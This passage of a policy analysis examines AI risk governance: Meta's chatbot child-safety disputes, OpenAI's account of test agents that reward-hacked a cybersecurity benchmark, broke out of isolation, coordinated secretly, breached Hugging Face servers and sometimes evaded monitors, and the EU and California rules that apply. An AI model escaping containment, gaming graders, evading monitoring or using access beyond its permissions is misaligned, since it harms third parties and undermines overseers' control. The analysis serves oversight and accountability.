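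On other points the safety staff apparently lost. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should emphasise choice and non-censorship. In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use. One said staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the AI off, but the generative AI team's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought Meta's approach to sexualised AI companions was unwise.

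Zuckerberg wrote none of these messages, so they are other people's accounts of his views. Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking" and said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The messages also don't show who wrote or approved the passage that Reuters found. But they leave little doubt that Meta's leadership knew about the general danger. Senator Edward Markey had also warned the company in 2023 that chatbots posed serious risks to minors.

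Meta's child-safety staff had already identified the risk and proposed safeguards, but people with more authority went ahead without some of them. This suggests that Meta accepted the risk. Adding another category to its review would probably have made no difference, because the safety staff lacked the power to require a solution.

A jury in the New Mexico case later ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding the full extent of its apps' harm to mental health. In August 2026 a judge ordered measures to protect young users and a further $567 million (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). The verdict was about Meta's apps in general, so it doesn't settle whether the chatbot rules were lawful. Also in August, four other states went to trial against Meta in federal court, accusing it of knowing that its products could hook children and lying about the danger (Ruwitch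 2026, *The child safety trial against Meta kicks off in federal court*).

The public learned about the chatbot rules from Reuters, and about the argument over parental controls from a lawsuit. The FTC's order already requires Meta to document which privacy safeguards it rejects in high-risk products and why, and to send that record to the assessor every quarter. If the order had covered children's safety as well as their data, Meta would have had to give the assessor its reason for refusing parental controls in 2024.

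## The Hugging Face incident: risks that arise before release

Meta's product reviews take place shortly before a launch, but a model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a research model it never intended to release when agents running on the model broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### What happened in July 2026

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI uses such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it will need at release. OpenAI gave the tasks to AI agents, copies of a model that work through a problem in many steps using software tools. It meant each agent to work alone, on an isolated machine with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, says the agents set up an improvised message board to communicate,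 reached the internet and looked for the answers to the test.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold those answers. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The research model did most of this, and the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Agents also attacked OpenAI's research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a computing cluster. The models involved that day included an unreleased relative of GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI says Astra itself took no part in the Hugging Face incident.

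Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. They were reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to score well. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found it.

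Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the breach the next day and made this public on 21 July. California's attorney general has since cited the incident in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI investigated with help from CrowdStrike, a security firm. METR and Redwood Research wrote a separate 91-page analysis of the agents' behavior. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents had started their first message board in May, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of it. Because of this limit on dates, the independent analysis did not cover the early warnings or the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster.

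### What OpenAI required before a test

Two OpenAI documents deal with severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is tied to legal requirements and applies to models above certain thresholds of computing power. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on those thresholds, so in principle it could cover a research prototype of any size. But most of its requirements for a model at the High level concern release or wide internal use, not a short test of a prototype.

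The stricter rule for Critical models requires safeguards during development. But OpenAI determines whether a model is Critical partly by running cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards, so that the results show the model's full ability. The model is therefore least restricted while OpenAI is still finding out what it can do. OpenAI can reduce this problem by acting on early evidence, as it did with Astra when it said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level and was already tightening its controls.

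OpenAI uses other AI models to read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour, but these monitors did not run on the July tests. Before the incident, the company had concentrated this monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered its riskiest activities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the research model could do.

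OpenAI's accounts differ on how much training it monitored. The technical report says monitoring focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads", while the company's post from the same day says it covered many frontier training runs. The difference matters because serious cases of agents sharing information without permission became more common during one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI found this only when it reviewed the records after the incident.

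The safeguards that could have stopped the attack fall into several groups:

| Safeguard | Did OpenAI require it for these tests? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | Yes | The agents got round it |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | No | OpenAI did not run it |
| Filters, instructions and automatic reviewers used in products | No | OpenAI left them off |
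| Escalation of warning signs | Partly: OpenAI had a response plan but later said it needed clearer rules | Staff let a test continue after an alert |
| Safeguards against misalignment for models at the High level in cybersecurity | Disputed | Critics said they were missing |

OpenAI required isolation but failed to achieve it. The company had tested its isolated machines, but the agents got past the isolation by combining flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI did not require monitoring.

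OpenAI had a good reason to leave off software that blocks attacks, because it would have hidden what the model could do. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can be done without interfering with a test. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the model, which may not have seemed worthwhile on a machine believed to be cut off from the internet.

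### The warnings before the breach

In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service that hosted the board. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the flaws it had found. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents broke out again the next day.

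Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The advice of 27 June comes closest to an accepted risk, since staff had evidence of a problem and let the test go on. But OpenAI says that even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. If so, OpenAI's decision-makers could not have knowingly accepted the danger. Better escalation might have helped even if OpenAI had added nothing to its list of risks.

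### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Five months earlier, in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework's protections at that level include safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company. They are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions. Critics, including a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI hadn't put these safeguards in place.

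OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Nolan (2026) describes the exchange in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*.

OpenAI interprets the safeguards as applying only when a model meets two conditions. High cyber capability has a published threshold, but long-range autonomy doesn't because it is one of OpenAI's research categories. An outsider could therefore check the first claim against a standard but had to rely on OpenAI's judgement for the second. A model could be in a tracked category, go through the full set of cyber tests and still fall outside the rule on misalignment.

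OpenAI's reading is somewhat reasonable, because a model that can write an attack but loses track of the task after an hour is less likely to cause serious harm on its own. But OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. It left out the safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't demonstrated autonomy, whereas it added controls for Astra because it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of capability. Under the Astra approach, OpenAI would have needed evidence in February that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy before leaving the safeguards out.

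After the July incident, Tyler Johnson, the Midas Project's founder, said the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy". The agents reportedly operated for days, and OpenAI itself says some kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the answer they needed, which is strong evidence for Johnson's view. OpenAI could still argue that the safeguards didn't apply because testing a prototype isn't large-scale internal deployment. The July model would then be out of scope because of how deployment is defined, as GPT-5.3-Codex was because of how autonomy is defined.

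### Whether the research model was Critical

Some critics went further and argued that the research model had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI says a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and build working attacks on them, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
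- It can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Johnson thought a plain reading of the standard put the model at the Critical level. But he conceded that the flaws the model used might not cover "all severity levels", since the standard might also require an attack that takes deep control of an operating system. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, also thought the model appeared to meet the standard, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that.

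Johnson's caveat doesn't affect the condition about attack strategies. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the condition's wording. OpenAI could object that the definition describes what "the model" can do, whereas in the incident many agents pooled their work. But people can run many copies of a model at once, so a definition that ignored what they achieve together would miss much of the danger.

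OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had evidently not given the research model that designation. It had nonetheless locked down the research model's weights by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. These steps went at least as far as the halt the critics wanted, but OpenAI took them as part of its incident response, so it didn't have to say whether the model had crossed the threshold.

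### Wider monitoring and tighter control of research

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest run for longer, which gave it time to strengthen its research systems. It also now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. Since August, the rule has covered all tool use by Astra. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

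When OpenAI replayed the July records through its expanded system, the system alerted the security team at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour.

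On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The new monitoring worked, but the isolation failed again, two months after the first breach.

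The monitoring rule also depends on OpenAI judging a model's capability correctly. The July research model was comparable in scale to Sol, so the new rule would probably have covered it. But OpenAI had underestimated that model, and if it wrongly judged another model to be weaker than Sol, the rule might not require monitoring.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that tracks its research workloads and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Every workload in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report by the Russian news outlet The Insider. This requirement comes closer than the other changes to the review that was missing in July, because it applies before a test starts. Its effectiveness will depend on what a justification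 must contain and how independent the approver is.

OpenAI also turned the incident into a test for later models. It gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated setting, with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The result is good evidence that Astra is less likely to repeat this failure, though the September incident shows that models can still find other ways past the controls.

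### Safety cases and the three-stage review

OpenAI's proposal for safety cases would give more people the power to stop a training run. Several senior managers, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would consider both in their performance reviews.

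Separate vetoes would be a considerable change because leadership can currently act without the Safety Advisory Group. But the reviewers would still be OpenAI executives, and a chief scientist might be reluctant to stop a run that his own researchers need.

The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. Under that wording, a test like ExploitGym might not need a safety case either, unless OpenAI ran it as part of training. Control Room's rule is broader because it includes tests.

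On 18 November OpenAI described how its safeguards change as a model moves from research to internal deployment and then to release. Containment matters most during research. In internal deployment, staff can connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, so OpenAI depends more on alignment tests and close monitoring. At release it adds protection against customer misuse and large-scale misaligned behaviour.

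The safety reviews come between these stages. The July tests took place during the research stage, so a review at the end of that stage would have come too late. Protection has to come from rules that apply during the research itself, especially isolation, monitoring and approval of each workload.

### The missing framework

In July OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had been responsible for the framework. Constantin reported that the company called this streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. OpenAI reassigned the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated summary of press reports.

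Spreading the work could bring safety staff closer to the researchers who train and test models, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to check whether the whole list of risks is still right. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee keep their formal roles, but they need someone to prepare the evidence and propose changes.

OpenAI announced the rewrite of the framework on 18 August. It said it intended to involve outside organisations and that the new version would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. If it does, the framework would cover the stage at which the July incident happened. In the announcement, OpenAI did not say whether long-range autonomy or any other form of loss of control would become a tracked category.

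OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November. Its *Safety* news page listed Control Room and an updated Model Spec between 7 October and 9 November, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's call on 30 November for industry-wide limits was a separate proposal.

Until the new version appears, OpenAI's stricter rules for research are spread across blog posts, guidelines and internal systems. Many are more demanding than the April 2025 framework, but OpenAI can change them without following the framework's amendment procedure. OpenAI has also still not published a threshold for the autonomy that would trigger its safeguards against misalignment, so the question from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute remains open.

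## The European code: a risk list set by regulators

OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework whenever it chooses, and in 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework. It has less freedom in Europe, where it has signed a code of practice that requires every signatory to assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation.

### What the AI Act requires

The code is meant to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and the harm must be able to spread at scale.

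Developers of these models have to test them, including with simulated attacks. They also have to assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have a longer transition period.

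### Who wrote the code and who signed it

Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code. They spent nine months on the safety and security chapter, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Three chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, with separate chapters on transparency and copyright.

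Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes that regulators expect companies either to sign the code or to comply with its chapters in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Meta's framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological dangers. If Meta relied on that list in Europe, it would probably have to show why loss of control and manipulation aren't systemic risks of its models.

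### How a risk gets onto the European list

The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires signatories to assess these risks for every model it covers:

- CBRN: helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
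- Cyber offence: helping people carry out large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". It also sets risk tiers, which must be measurable and are defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

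The code sets the list of risks, but each company writes its own tiers and decides how much risk to accept. A signatory could set a tier for manipulation so high that its models never reach it, but it would have to justify that choice to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

The company must also look for risks beyond these four. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples, including harm to public mental health, privacy violations, discrimination, threats to democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. The company then decides which of these risks its model could cause on a systemic scale.

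This test is broader than the ones companies use in their own frameworks. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. Under the code, speed and irreversibility count towards a risk being systemic, but neither is essential. The number of people a model reaches also counts, so a slow harm spread over hundreds of millions of users could qualify.

The risk must still be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the code doesn't settle whether sycophancy meets that condition. GPT-4o's flattery reached an enormous number of people and could have damaged their mental health, but much weaker models also flatter their users, so OpenAI could argue that the risk doesn't come from advanced capabilities. A critic could answer that people trust and confide in a chatbot because it is so capable.

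When identifying risks, companies must consider information from the AI Office and its Scientific Panel of independent experts as well as their own ideas. Regulators can therefore raise a new risk without amending the code, though the company decides whether to add it to its list. The code also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours". Most of the frameworks in SaferAI's comparison lacked such testing.

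### OpenAI's framework for Europe

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is the public summary of the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the code. The summary also serves as OpenAI's framework under California law. The AI Office receives the full, unredacted version, which may cover things the summary leaves out.

OpenAI includes in its definition of systemic risk any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That is a far lower bar than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. It lists the same four risks as the code, but it has developed them to very different degrees:

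| Risk | Tiers in the public framework | Does OpenAI estimate probability and severity? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Yes |
| CBRN | Three, but the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats | Yes |
| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls exploratory except for self-improvement | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No |

Cyber offence most clearly shows how the process should work. OpenAI's definition follows the code's almost word for word. A tier 1 model gives help similar to what public resources offer, or assists with known kinds of attack. A tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automatically find and exploit useful flaws. Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical.

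Before release, OpenAI runs tests whose scores roughly indicate a model's tier, and it sets the important cutoffs in advance. Low scores on some tests can help rule out a tier, but high scores don't prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also considers evidence such as expert red teaming and outside evaluations before making an overall judgement. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards.

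The tiers for loss of control are much harder to apply. At tier 2, a model can handle long, complex tasks about as well as an expert and can "reliably evade detection", including by systems that read its chain of thought. At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is escaping human control. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to, so its tier could depend on how often evasion must succeed to count as reliable. The summary gives no figure, although the code requires tiers to be measurable.

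These tiers at least describe autonomy, which has no threshold in the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI doesn't connect them to the misalignment safeguards that critics said were missing for GPT-5.3-Codex. The public summary also doesn't outline the safeguards OpenAI would need at each tier or estimate when it will reach the next one, though the code asks companies to do both.

### Nuclear and radiological threats

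OpenAI includes nuclear and radiological attacks in its definition of CBRN risk, but it doesn't specify in any tier what a model would have to do to create a serious danger of either. A model reaches tier 2 if it can help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. Tier 3 covers a highly dangerous new threat, with a biological agent as the example, or a model that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

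OpenAI gives two reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently. One is secrecy, which it also cited in 2025 for making them a research category. The other is that building one requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get however good the advice is.

The point about materials is a good reason to estimate a low probability, but under the code, a low estimate isn't a reason to leave out a tier. The point about secrecy is weaker, because the code's drafters evidently expected this difficulty. The code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among the methods a company can use, meaning tests on related, unclassified knowledge.

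Both reasons also apply mainly to nuclear weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material, for example with ordinary explosives, and needs no fissile material or working warhead. OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models for both dangers and consult national security experts. It could argue that it has met the code's literal requirements, because the code counts CBRN as a single risk and OpenAI has tiers for it. But on that reading, a company could comply by studying only one of the four kinds of weapon.

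### Manipulation without a tier

The gap is clearer for manipulation, which has a heading among the risk tiers in OpenAI's framework but no tiers under it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

Its main argument, repeated under that heading, is that monitoring how people use a model after release may handle these harms better than testing it beforehand. It gives influence operations as an example. This makes some sense, because an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and a plan for reaching it, and a laboratory test of one model covers none of these.

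The code requires monitoring after release as well as tests before it. It requires tiers for all four risks and allows a company to use other criteria only for risks outside the four. It also requires an estimate of probability and severity, which can be as rough as a rating of "moderate". OpenAI publishes neither. The newness of the field doesn't excuse the omission, because the code asks companies to take particular care where the science can't yet support a complete assessment.

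OpenAI's definition also has a narrower emphasis. Its examples are election interference and other coordinated campaigns, while the code focuses especially on conversations over many turns and on people who don't realise that a model is influencing them. A model that persuaded one senior official, or one of OpenAI's own safety staff, would fit the code's definition much more easily than it would fit OpenAI's examples.

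If the full version has no tier either, OpenAI appears not to comply with this part of the code. It could still defend its approach, because the code allows alternative methods when a company can demonstrate equal or better results with greater efficiency. But that would be hard to demonstrate without first measuring the risk. The Act has also banned certain manipulative and deceptive uses of AI since February 2025, as Legal 500 notes, so some of the worst conduct is illegal regardless of a company's tiers.

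### Other signatories and other harms

Google DeepMind has gone further on manipulation, with a threshold that can hold back a release. But the threshold includes no figure for the scale of harm, so it may not meet the code's requirement for measurable tiers either. Anthropic signed the code while using a version of its policy that omitted persuasion. Either company may have given the AI Office a separate document, as OpenAI did, so readers can't tell from its public framework whether the company complies.

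None of the three companies' public frameworks adds a risk outside the code's four. Google DeepMind lists the automation of AI research separately, but this falls under loss of control in the code. OpenAI says it consults academics, industry bodies and governments when choosing risks, but it names four categories without saying which others it considered. The code requires a fuller account in the Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office by the time they release a model. The public gets at most a summary, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI considered including mental health.

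The code could also cover changes like OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A company must revise its Model Report when a material change in the model's capabilities or "propensities" (tendencies to behave in certain ways) undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish a full assessment before releasing it. OpenAI's summary mentions changes in capabilities and use, but not propensities. It also exempts OpenAI from updating the report every six months if capabilities haven't materially changed, whereas the code allows this only if propensities haven't changed either. Sycophancy is a propensity, so OpenAI's wording could leave out changes like the GPT-4o update.

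European lawmakers have dealt directly with one harm outside the four. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The code only lists such material among the examples a company should consider. The ban applies whether or not a company considers the harm systemic, and a breach can cost the company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

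### Independent outside evaluation

The code also requires companies that sign it to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks before release, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators can't depend financially on a company they evaluate or let it control their conclusions. They should have enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's chain of thought and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The code suggests that 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations.

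A company doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or safer. The second is when the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while few people have the skills, but a company could exploit it by setting terms that good evaluators won't accept.

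After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for further research, again with an exception for models similar to safe ones. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

OpenAI's summary is less definite. The code says signatories "will ensure" that outsiders evaluate the model, but the summary says OpenAI "may solicit" help from outside experts, including independent evaluators. OpenAI did use outside testers for Astra, so it may do more in practice than the summary commits it to.

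Outside evaluation is more useful for checking how well a company has assessed the risks it identified than for finding risks it missed. Before release, the evaluators' duty relates to a risk already on the company's list, and nothing in the code entitles them to add another. Researchers who get access after release have more freedom to publish unexpected findings, but by then people are using the model.

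### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it gained its powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A larger group received questions about copyright and training data.

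Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the AI Office asked companies how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they use safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. The companies also received guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

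In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. They had voluntarily disclosed documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

The AI Office has stronger powers if the answers are poor. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying. It can also evaluate a model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It can require a company to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch,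 *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

To use these powers well, the Commission must be able to check what companies tell it. By September it was building secure facilities where it could test advanced models itself. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could report that a company had ignored a risk its own staff had raised.

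There is no public sign that the AI Office has challenged any company's choice of risks. The reported questions are about security, evaluators and monitoring, not about why a company left a risk off its list or has no tier for manipulation. Mätzler says that developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. Those duties include assessing systemic risks, so the AI Office may have raised the matter privately. In mid-October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies and had not found a breach. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

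### Models that were never released

The incidents that prompted some of these questions may fall outside the Act. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. On a strict reading, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to assess that model's systemic risks, however dangerous the model was. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers have contested whether the Act covers these incidents.

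Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The code partly supports her, because its signatories recognise that they should also manage risks during development, with lighter tests at chosen points. But it requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market, and a code that helps companies comply with the Act can't extend it to models the Act excludes. OpenAI's framework is even narrower, applying to released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get round human oversight.

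The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the attack and had just been released. If Sol was on the European market by then, the exclusion for research models would not cover it. In that case, OpenAI would have had to assess the risk of losing control of Sol before releasing it, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved.

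## US state laws: the company writes the framework and the state enforces it

Unlike the European AI Act, California's main law on advanced AI does not exclude research models. It covers dangers from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it can apply to a model the company never intends to release. But it gives companies more freedom than the European code does. Each company writes its own rules for managing those dangers, and the state can penalise it for breaking them.

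California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

### Who has to comply, and with what

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers don't need a framework, but they must publish basic facts about each release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

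A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. Among other things, the framework has to describe how the company:

- sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them
- reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- protects unreleased models from theft
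- manages the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The law requires a description of each subject but sets few minimum standards. For example, a company must set thresholds but decides where to put them. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The law doesn't specify what a justification must contain, so one as brief as OpenAI's for dropping persuasion in 2025 might be enough.

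When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

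### Reports on internal use and incidents

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption makes sense because a summary might describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, but it prevents outsiders from comparing what companies examined. A summary can be only as broad as the company's own assessment, and SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the underlying tests or add a risk to the assessment.

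Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This category is narrow, as the Hugging Face breach shows. Two of the four kinds of incident require a death or injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The breach caused no reported deaths or injuries, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion.

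The remaining kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so that exception might not apply, but OpenAI could argue that the agents broke out of isolation without deceiving anyone. It's therefore uncertain whether OpenAI had to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far, even though the law was written for such incidents.

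### Four harms and the legal definition

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the casualty figure at 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

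1. Give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
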